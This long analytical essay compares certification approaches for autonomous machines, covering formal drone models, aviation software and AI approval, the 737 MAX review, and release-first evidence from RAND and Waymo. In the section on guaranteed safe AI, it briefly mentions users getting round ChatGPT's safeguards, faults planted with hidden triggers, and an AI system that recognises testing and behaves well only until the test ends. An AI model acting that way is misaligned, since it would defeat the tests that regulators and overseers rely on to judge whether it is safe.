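Badings and colleagues tried their method on a model of a drone that carries a load across a valley in changing winds. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters. The requirement for each day is that some strategy gives the drone at least a 90% chance of reaching its target safely. When all the weather conditions were equally likely, the drone could meet this requirement on at least 90.6% of days, with 99.99% confidence. The paper's text gives the sample size as 1,000, but a table gives 5,000, which fits the width of the bounds.

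The 90.6% is the share of days that pass, not the share of deliveries that succeed. A day can pass even if one delivery in ten fails, so the guaranteed success rate for deliveries over all days is 0.906 × 0.9, or about 82%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed weather. For the same drone and valley, the bound fell to 77.0% when Badings and colleagues made wind towards the north twice as likely as in other directions, and to 76.8% when they did the same for wind towards the west. Taking more samples from the wrong weather distribution would narrow the bound but not correct it.

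The operator must also know the day's weather before choosing a strategy. That seems reasonable for wind but less so for p1, because no forecast gives a drone's chance of losing its connection. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, work on this harder problem. They look for a strategy with one guarantee for unseen environments, and learn each sampled environment from data instead of assuming its probabilities are known. This is closer to what a regulator would want before letting a drone into a new district.

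### Whether the model can grow

The number of states in a model like this one grows quickly. On a grid of ten by ten intersections, the drone has 100 possible positions, the robot has 100, and the connection is either on or off, which makes 20,000 states. A second robot raises that to two million and a third to 200 million, and adding pedestrians would raise it further.

Bakirtzis and colleagues answer that scalability is not an issue for dynamic certification, because only part of the proof has to come from the formal model and the rest comes from testing. They argue that static certification must test everything a system might do, whereas their approach can concentrate on behaviour that leads to losses. Regulators and designers could also simplify the surroundings, or require proof from the model only that the system returns to normal after something goes wrong.

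Experiments by members of the same group suggest that the problem is real. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues computed strategies for a driverless car on a small city grid with traffic lights and one pedestrian. For the simplest task, getting to a destination, the computation took 51 seconds on a grid of size three, which had 2,916 states. A grid of size four had 708,588 states, 243 times as many, and the computation did not finish in the time allowed. The car could see only the lights directly ahead of it, which made the computation much harder than if everything had been visible, but a real drone won't always know where the robot is either.

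The results for sampling are more encouraging. Badings and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given confidence does not depend on how many states or parameters the model has. Their analysis of the valley took nine and a half minutes with 5,000 samples. Storm still has to check every sample, though, and the time this takes is hard to predict from the model's size alone. In their other experiments, 1,000 samples took 157 seconds for a model with about 866,000 states, but less than a fifth of a second for one with 8.4 million.

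Bakirtzis and colleagues defend small models with the good argument that a machine that behaves unsafely in a simple grid is unlikely to behave safely in a real street. Failure on the grid is therefore a strong reason to refuse a permit, but success there is only a weak reason to grant one.

Their plan to concentrate on behaviour that leads to losses also requires someone to know which behaviour that is, and in an open world the dangerous cases may be the ones nobody thought to include. They are right that a formal model can be useful without covering everything. But testers have to try whatever the model leaves out on real machines, in real time, so scalability is a problem for them too.

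### When the model and the tests agree

The paper's other doubtful claim is that agreement between model and tests ensures safety, and the ten-step calculation shows how this could be false. Suppose the company flies its drone in a quiet suburb, measures p1 at 0.15, and finds that about 93% of flights succeed, as the formula predicts. The regulator then permits the drone wherever p1 is at most 0.15.

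In the town centre the connection is just as good, so the drone meets the condition. But the drone and robot now serve the same few busy shops, and a forced landing has a 20% chance of hitting the robot instead of 5%. The chance of success falls to (1 − 0.2 × 0.15)¹⁰, or 73.7%. The permit's condition covers the connection, which the company measured, but the added danger comes from the chance of hitting the robot, which everyone had treated as fixed. The paper's assumption that the robot moves at random could fail in much the same way.

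The model omits some hazards. The paper's example defines a crash as the drone landing on the robot, so landing on a pedestrian doesn't count as one. Tests on an industrial estate with few people could match the model perfectly without revealing this omission.

Better statistics help with only part of this. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, show how to turn test counts into a range of plausible values for unknown parameters that affect several parts of a model. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities, with known weights that depend on where the rover is. The counts from each place therefore limit what the two reliabilities can be, and the engineer keeps only the values that fit all the counts.

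Suppose, using invented numbers, that only channel A matters at one place, and tests put its reliability between 0.8 and 0.9. At another place the two channels count equally, and tests put the chance of success between 0.7 and 0.8. Then the reliability of channel B must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. The engineer therefore knows that the rover's chance of success is in that range at a place where only channel B matters, even if the rover has never been there.

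An inference like this would help a regulator who wanted to extend a permit with few new tests, but it holds only if the weights are right. Schnitzer and colleagues' guarantee depends on the assumption that the model's structure is known and only its parameter values are unknown. For the delivery drone, an engineer might assume that p1 is the same at every intersection and pool all the test flights. If the signal is poor behind one tower block, the pooled estimate could look precise and still be badly wrong there.

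Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, who include three of the four people who proposed this use of the models, are more careful. They write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system", and that the greatest barrier to certification is ensuring that earlier assumptions agree with the formal model. Counting successful flights would not be enough to check those assumptions, but a tester could also measure how often forced landings hit the robot, compare the connection at different intersections, and send the robot to the places where the drone most often comes down.

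## The case for guarantees before deployment

An operator can check the assumptions behind a drone permit by flying more drones, but people on the ground may be hurt if an assumption is wrong. Supporters of guarantees before deployment want the developer to show that a machine is safe while the only people it can hurt are those who have agreed to work with it.

Civil aviation is the best example for advocates of guarantees before deployment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the world's airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years, and that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than a decade. The report also investigates how the same certification system approved the 737 MAX, two of which crashed.

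### Why settle safety first

Some harm is permanent. If a delivery drone falls on a child, withdrawing its permit can protect other children but can't undo the injury. A narrow first permit limits how many people a machine can hurt, but not how badly. Software makes this worse because every copy has the same fault. A bug triggered by the clocks going back, for example, could stop a whole fleet of robots in the road within the same hour.

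The case for guarantees also depends on who has the burden of proof when nobody knows whether a machine is safe. If a regulator must show that a machine is dangerous before restricting it, the developer can release it without knowing the risks and has little reason to look for faults. Requiring the developer to show that the machine is safe keeps it off the street until then, and gives the people who know the design best a reason to find out more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting this burden on the developer of any AI system above some threshold of risk or capability. This is a strong argument against releasing systems before showing they are safe, but a weaker one against dynamic certification, because London and Danks also make the developer earn each permission.

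Criteria are harder to bargain down if they are written before any company has results, because nobody yet knows which threshold will suit whom. Once a company has invested in hundreds of robots, it has a strong incentive to argue that the limit is too strict if their fault rate is slightly above it. A regulator who regularly revises permissions has to resist that argument at each revision. Common criteria also let a city compare two companies' robots, which is difficult if each company has negotiated its own list of streets on its own evidence.

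Developers can benefit too, since they can design to known requirements and raise money on that basis. But the requirements have to exist first. In July 2024 the FAA acknowledged in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that uncertainty about acceptable methods was keeping AI products out of aviation.

New kinds of aircraft face a similar problem. Type certification for electric air taxis and similar aircraft has historically taken years, according to Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, a law firm's briefing on a bill meant to speed it up. The FAA settles novel questions in issue papers, each written for a single project. The bill would require the agency to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and creating stable policy where practicable. Until then, a manufacturer may have to go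 through the full approval process for a new design without knowing exactly what it has to prove.

### What an aircraft maker has to show

Aviation engineers list the ways each function could fail, judge how bad each result would be, and set stricter targets for worse results. These are the customary figures for large airliners, with the matching levels of software assurance.

| Worst result of the failure | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
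|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Minor | May be more frequent than that | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. A type of failure exactly as likely as the catastrophic limit allows would have about a 9% chance of happening in that fleet. But the limit applies to each type of failure separately. If the aircraft had a hundred types of catastrophic failure, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average.

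No test programme can fly enough hours to measure a failure rate of one per billion hours, so engineers argue from the design that a system achieves it. Suppose a disaster requires two sensors to fail in the same hour. If each fails once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a billion hours. This estimate does not hold if a single cause, such as ice, can block both sensors at once. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same reasoning to show how analysing a system's structure can support stronger claims than testing alone.

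This arithmetic doesn't work for software, which never wears out. A faulty line of code fails every time the conditions that trigger it arise. Aviation authorities therefore regulate how software is developed, mainly through the DO-178C standard, which both the American and European authorities accept. The developer breaks the requirements for the aircraft down into requirements for each system, then for its software, and must be able to trace the code back through all of them. Testers base their tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. The developer has to explain or remove any code that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended. The work gets more demanding from the standard's level D up to level A.

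The type certificate comes at the end of this process, which takes about five years for a typical large aircraft. The maker must then keep watching for problems in service, and the authority can order repairs or ground the fleet. "One late test" therefore describes aviation poorly. An aviation official sees years of records of how people designed, analysed and tested the machine, whereas fifty trials with a child-sized dummy would show what one robot did on one afternoon.

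The deeper disagreement with dynamic certification is about how much a developer must know at the start. As part of the initial approval, the FAA expects the developer of a trained AI system to consider the whole range of operating conditions the system will meet during its life. London and Danks doubt that anyone can describe that range for a machine in an open world.

### Machine learning and the frozen model

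Engineers train a neural network on examples, which produces numerical weights that nobody can trace to a requirement such as "detect an obstacle on the runway". The usual measure of test coverage also fails. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

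The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Suppose a drone uses a neural network to find safe landing places. If the network is frozen, its maker can collect images from real flights, train a second version and submit it for approval. If the network adjusts itself after every flight, the maker has no finished version to submit and has to show that the learning process itself is safe.

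The FAA suggests that learning systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or "recurrent certification". This is close to dynamic certification, whose supporters want to change the FAA's methods. But the FAA also calls work on learning systems a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected that work to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It thought the US and other authorities might agree on methods for highly critical frozen systems in three to five years.

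European officials set much the same limits. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) initially accepts only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B. In the draft presented by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), the first issue of their joint transatlantic standard is similarly limited to non-adaptive systems up to level C.

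EASA's proposals have since moved towards more capable systems. In November 2025 the agency responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (quoted in AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers operations with no human user present. A system can learn by trial and error in a simulator and still be frozen before it flies, so adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself admit systems that keep learning in service. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

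The first American approvals are modest. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a level D function because a poor recommendation does little harm and the pilot can ignore it. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, the conditions it was designed for and its test results. The two then agreed in an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network had to meet the same safety benchmarks as conventional software at that level.

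The FAA describes this approach as gradual. It wants to gain experience with experimental aircraft, small drones and minor functions before it accepts AI in more critical uses. For a small drone, it thinks level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. But each product still needs approval before anyone relies on it. Experience with the altitude network helps the FAA decide what to require of the next network, whereas under dynamic certification that experience would also change what the altitude network itself is allowed to do.

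Machine learning also weakens aviation's practice of trusting a system because it was developed through a good process. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the joint standard's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wants more evidence about the finished model. Developers would have to show, for instance, how large its errors are likely to be, how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The altitude network has a limited set of inputs, so its developer can plausibly do this. It would be much harder for the developer of a camera system that has to recognise anything that might appear on a pavement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology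 with confidence.

### A number with a proof behind it

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers give an AI system a quantitative limit on the harm it can do, backed by a proof or a comparable check, rather than rely on a well-documented process alone. They call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, and their paper sets out a research programme for it.

Proponents of guarantees before deployment argue that testers can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a fault that is practically impossible to detect without knowing its trigger, and an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Proponents draw a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within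 the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

A guarantee of this kind has three components, and the delivery-drone example by Bakirtzis and colleagues contains a small version of each.

| Component | What it does | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings | The Markov decision process for the drone and the ground robot |
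| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | "No crash until the goal" |
| Verifier | Checks that the system meets the specification within the model, and gives others a certificate to audit | Storm, which does the checking |

The best result is a proof that the system meets its specification for every input. Failing that, the verifier might give a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of this limit that improves with more computing time.

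All of these guarantees hold only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the dangers. They also want the specification to reflect a level of risk chosen by society, ideally through collective deliberation. For a delivery drone, the model would have to include pedestrians, gusts between buildings and perhaps horses startled by the noise, and somebody would have to decide whether startling a horse counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, but they point to theoretical proposals for both.

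Their main objection to testing also applies to proofs. They warn that a driverless car's test record could stop being valid if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. A proof based on a model of today's drivers would go out of date in the same way. Engineers could allow for aggressive driving in the model, but if they allow for everything a driver might conceivably do, they may be able to prove that the car is safe only when it stays parked.

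Abate, one of the paper's authors, later showed with Schnitzer and Parker how engineers can learn unknown probabilities from data, but the guarantees still depend on the model having the right structure.

A written world model has one advantage over a large set of test results because a critic can read it and notice if it omits something important, such as pedestrians. This is valuable even if the proof never covers everything that could happen on a street. For now, though, a regulator who required a guarantee this strong for a pavement robot would in effect ban it. Some supporters of guarantees might accept such a ban for machines that could do enough damage.

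### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending the certificate of an earlier 737. Some of the design rules the agency applied dated from 1967, when it certified the original 737. The new version had different engines and a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input.

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall and set off MCAS (DW, *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*). A function that depends on one sensor lacks the redundancy that would make a dangerous failure rare.

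The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to carry out the Joint Authorities Technical Review. They found that MCAS had changed during certification from a relatively benign function into a much more aggressive one. Boeing had designed it for high-speed turns and then modified it to act at low speed as well, but the safety assessments did not consistently reflect the changes.

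Following FAA guidance, Boeing had also assumed that pilots would immediately relieve heavy control forces by re-trimming the aircraft or changing its configuration. The crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. They faced a complex emergency and a heavy workload, which the people certifying the aircraft may not have anticipated. Information about MCAS was dropped from Boeing's draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function either.

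The case undermines the claim that fixed criteria resist commercial pressure. The FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees, and the reviewers heard of signs that these employees were under undue pressure. The FAA office overseeing this work had too few experienced specialists to judge MCAS independently. Criteria set in advance protect the public only if someone independent checks whether the aircraft meets them.

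The review also supports London and Danks's point about open-ended lists. Christopher Hart, who chaired it, wrote in his covering letter that regulations are less likely to cover every conceivable scenario as systems become more complex. An aircraft can therefore comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

But incremental approval does no better. The MAX was the fourth generation of a design that Boeing had extended for fifty years, and the rules let Boeing leave unaffected parts of the aircraft out of the new assessment. The reviewers found that this worked for separate changes but missed their cumulative effects. They recommended assessing aircraft functions "not in an incremental and fragmented manner, but holistically". A regulator who extends a robot's permit a few streets at a time could make the same mistake, because each extension can look small even when the last street is very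 different from the first.

A cautious start might not have exposed the fault either. More than nineteen months passed between certification and the first crash, so a year of trial flights could easily have ended without a warning. The FAA then responded too weakly to the crash. Nine days later, it ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews how to handle the runaway trim. The aircraft kept flying, its safety still depended on pilots responding correctly, and a second one crashed four months later. The FAA grounded the fleet in the United States three days after that. An agency practising dynamic certification would have had the same evidence in November 2018 and faced the same choice between adding a condition and stopping the flights.

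The most useful missing test would probably have been to fail the sensor in a simulator flown by ordinary airline crews who had not been warned. Bakirtzis and colleagues recommend this kind of exploratory testing, but aviation regulators could require it before granting a certificate, when a failed test would mean expense and delay but no deaths. The case therefore supports adding exploratory tests to prior approval at least as much as it supports moving to dynamic certification.

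The FAA has since tried to make important information harder to miss. Its notice on policy for large airliners, *N 8110.120*, describes set ways for applicants for a new or amended certificate to mark certain information as "safety critical".

### Approving the flight as well as the aircraft

European drone rules show that a regulator can require evidence in advance and still approve a particular use in a particular context. The EU exempts low-risk flights from prior authorisation and treats the riskiest much like crewed aviation. For most flights in between, an operator needs authorisation for the specific operation, and usually applies using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities.

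The operator first describes the planned flights, then scores the risk on the ground and the risk in the air. The ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. The air risk depends on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A parachute or another safeguard can lower the ground score. Together, the two scores place the operation at one of six levels, and a higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone's design, its maintenance and the training of its crew. At the top two levels, the drone needs a type certificate. The operator must also show that a drone that goes out of control is unlikely to stray into a neighbouring area where it would be more dangerous.

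A delivery company could therefore get permission to fly a drone over farmland but be refused permission to fly the same drone over a town. The authorisation covers something very close to a use-context pair, and the authority can later amend or withdraw it. The company can apply for the town first if it can meet the stricter requirements, because the assessment depends mainly on what the company can show before the flights begin. Under dynamic certification, the company would usually start over the farmland, and testers would use those flights to look for faults that could matter over the town.

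## The case for releasing first and correcting later

Guarantees before deployment and dynamic certification both keep a machine off the street until somebody approves it. Supporters of releasing first reply that the street is already dangerous. In the United States, 39,345 people died on the roads in 2024, or about 108 a day, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They work for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Supporters argue that if a driverless car is even slightly safer than the average driver, delaying its release leads to deaths it would have prevented, although accident reports won't attribute them to the delay.

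In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, also complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the number of deaths that human drivers cause.

### What use teaches

Airbags are a good precedent for releasing first. General Motors put them on the road in the early 1970s, and some early designs endangered people who were sitting out of position. Manufacturers improved the designs over the following decades. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. A regulator who insisted on a harmless airbag before release could have prevented the 320 deaths, but far more people would have died if the wait had been long.

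Deployment also produces evidence much faster than testing. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, writes that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive far enough without a death to show that it is safe, but 10,000 cars would need about six weeks. She concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test, and that overly strict standards might prevent it from ever happening.

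A software team can also correct every car in a fleet after one car makes a mistake, whereas a person who narrowly misses a cyclist improves only their own driving. 4brad's blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that each mistake therefore makes the whole system safer. It adds that company boards worry about liability when they decide whether to deploy.

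A company that releases a dangerous car may have to compensate the victims, pay for a recall and win back its customers. Fear of these consequences is supposed to make companies careful, as a regulator otherwise would. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that helped to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Such penalties can make other companies careful, but they come after someone has been hurt, and a company can't pay more compensation than it has money for.

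### *The Enemy of Good*

In a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND tried to measure the harm caused by delaying automated cars. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user supplies all the inputs, including how much driving grows, how much ordinary cars improve, when and how fast automated cars spread, and how much extra travel they cause. The user also specifies how safe automated cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can be upgraded.

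The main reason to release early is to reach the stage when much safer cars do most of the driving sooner, because most of the benefit comes then. By a rough calculation, cars that were 10% safer and did 1% of American driving would have prevented about 39 of the 39,345 American road deaths in 2024. If they were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving, they would have prevented about 28,000.

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures. They found that the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all the conditions they explored, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures in detail.

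| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time from sale to 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, but puts them on sale twenty years sooner. Most of the extra 520,000 lives saved therefore seem to come from the head start in adoption rather than from faster learning. A regulator who issued narrow permits in 2020 and widened them steadily could keep much of that head start, especially as few people buy a new kind of car in its first years. Kalra and Groves did not model such a policy, but Kalra told RAND that the right answer was probably somewhere between the two thresholds.

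The comparison also assumes that the regulator can tell when a car has become 10% safer than a human driver. The researchers acknowledged that there was no accepted way to find out before wide use. If the regulator is wrong and the car is 10% more dangerous, early release causes more deaths until somebody notices. The researchers also warned that one bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

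### What has happened since 2017

At least one company's cars now look much better than the 10% threshold. Teoh and his co-authors read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower over about 50 million miles without a human driver. The difference varied by city. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurance industry's road safety institute (IIHS), puts the rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

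Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population.

These results weaken the argument for releasing cars when they are only 10% safer. Waymo came close to the stricter thresholds, at least for crashes and claims, with small fleets in a few cities and long before anyone could buy its cars. If careful early use can make a car that safe within a few years, waiting for a high standard does much less harm than a twenty-year delay would. But Waymo's cars drove those miles on public roads, so the results don't support keeping cars off the road until they are proven safe.

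Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early-release scenario. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Americans drive about 19,000 times as far in a year. There is no federal approval process that could explain the slow start, although some states require permits and some federal equipment rules still assume a human driver.

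It is less clear whether driving more makes the cars safer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents causing injury or damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, across all American automated vehicles. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so the total number of incidents still nearly doubled. The mileage is also an estimate, scaled up from Waymo's announcements using a guess at its market share. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used California mileage from December 2020 to November 2024 and found only a slight downward trend, which could easily have been chance. It also counted some incidents from outside California.

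### How American law corrects a fault

Because manufacturers certify their own cars, US federal law depends on finding faults after release. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The agency then opened an investigation. Such an investigation can end in a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update.

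A fault involving school buses shows how the process works. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, when children might be crossing.

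Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged that there had probably been earlier incidents, since the cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. This correction was much faster than the 737 MAX's, and nobody had to bring a vehicle to a garage.

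But the cars kept passing school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and similar ones. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

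Austin's school district had already proposed a simpler protection, asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when pupils travel to and from school. Topka, who directs the federal defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to. The district said Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Under dynamic certification, a regulator could have removed those hours from the permit until the company showed that its correction worked.

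Waymo accepted narrower limits in another case. On faster roads, its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. While the company worked on a permanent fix, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and NHTSA records that every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. A recall can therefore narrow the conditions in which a machine may operate, much as a regulator would under dynamic certification, though here the company chose the new limits.

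The agency also needs crash rates to judge how well a company is doing, but its reporting order covers crashes and not miles driven. Nobody can calculate a crash rate unless the operator publishes its mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that this limits comparisons of crash rates to the companies that do. Scanlon and colleagues know of only one company, their own employer, that has released both its mileage and its crash data for researchers, and a company with a poor record has little reason to do the same.

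Bakirtzis and colleagues reject "deploy and monitor" because they expect it to lead to repeated failures, and they want regulation to be less reactive. The school-bus case partly supports their view, since Waymo corrected the fault but its cars kept making what looked like the same mistake. However, dynamic certification might not have prevented the first incidents, because an update introduced the fault to cars already driving in those cities. A regulator could have caught it only by requiring tests around school buses before each release. Waymo's failures also have to be weighed against its overall record. In the IIHS study, its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

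### Federal policy in late 2026

The US government is removing rules written for human drivers. It has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In October NHTSA also proposed to stop requiring hand-operated turn signals in vehicles that only a computer can drive, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. These changes would help Tesla, whose Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* reports that the car is under investigation for lacking them.

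Truck drivers who stop on a highway shoulder normally have to set out warning devices, which a driverless truck can't do. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* reports that the federal truck safety agency now lets such trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead, under a five-year exemption from 7 October 2026. The agency had refused the same request in 2024 for lack of monitoring controls. When truckers objected that beacons might fail if a truck tipped over, the agency replied that it had "no data suggesting" that this would happen more often than problems with the usual triangles. This left the objectors to show that the beacons were worse, whereas supporters of prior guarantees want developers to show that a system is safe before it is deployed.

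Meanwhile, the Trump administration is working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to a series of mishaps (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The plan listed by the Office of Management and Budget begins with public comment on how to assess safety. NHTSA expects eventually to choose driving skills it can check with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. This approach resembles the Transportation Department's 2016 plan, which London and Danks first opposed. Much remains undecided, since the agency scheduled a workshop for the start of December on exemptions and the state of its guidance, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

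### When a small release pays

Economists have studied the choice between waiting and learning by release, and a small example shows the main trade-off. Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow delivery robots over two periods. Using them everywhere brings a gain of 1 per period if they are safe, but a loss of 6 if they are harmful. There is a 30% chance that they are harmful. After the first period, everyone knows whether the robots are safe, and the city either allows them everywhere or withdraws them accordingly.

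A ban yields 0. Full release has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1 in the first period. In the second, the city keeps the robots only if they are safe, so the expected value is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The total is −0.4, so full release is worse than a ban.

If the city allows only a tenth of the robots at first, the loss in the first period falls to a tenth of what it was, or 0.11, and the gain in the second is still 0.7. The total is +0.59, which makes the pilot the best choice.

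A real pilot might not reveal the truth. If the city learned nothing from it, the city would stop after the first period, because the odds would be as bad as before. The pilot is worth 0.7 × q − 0.11, where q is the chance that it reveals the truth, so it is better than a ban whenever q is above about 16%. A fairly uninformative pilot can therefore still be worth running, but not one on streets so easy that nothing could go wrong.

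A company may still prefer full release. Suppose it receives the whole gain but would pay for only 2 of the 6 units of harm, because it would go bankrupt or some victims would never sue. Full release is then worth 0.8 to the company and a pilot only 0.71. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would choose the pilot, as the city would. Liability can make companies cautious without an approval process, but only if they expect to pay for enough of the harm.

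*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a situation in which nobody knows at first how much harm a new algorithm will do to others. In the model, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough on its own to produce the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, however, requiring limited tests and holding developers liable comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. This supports part of the release-first position, since liability helps, but it also supports requiring a pilot that a company might otherwise skip.

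The example changes completely if even a small pilot can cause the whole loss, for instance if one robot could spread a fault to a city's entire traffic system.

| Choice | Harm grows with the number of robots | Any release can cause the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| 10% pilot | +0.59 | −1.03 |
| Full release | −0.4 | −0.4 |

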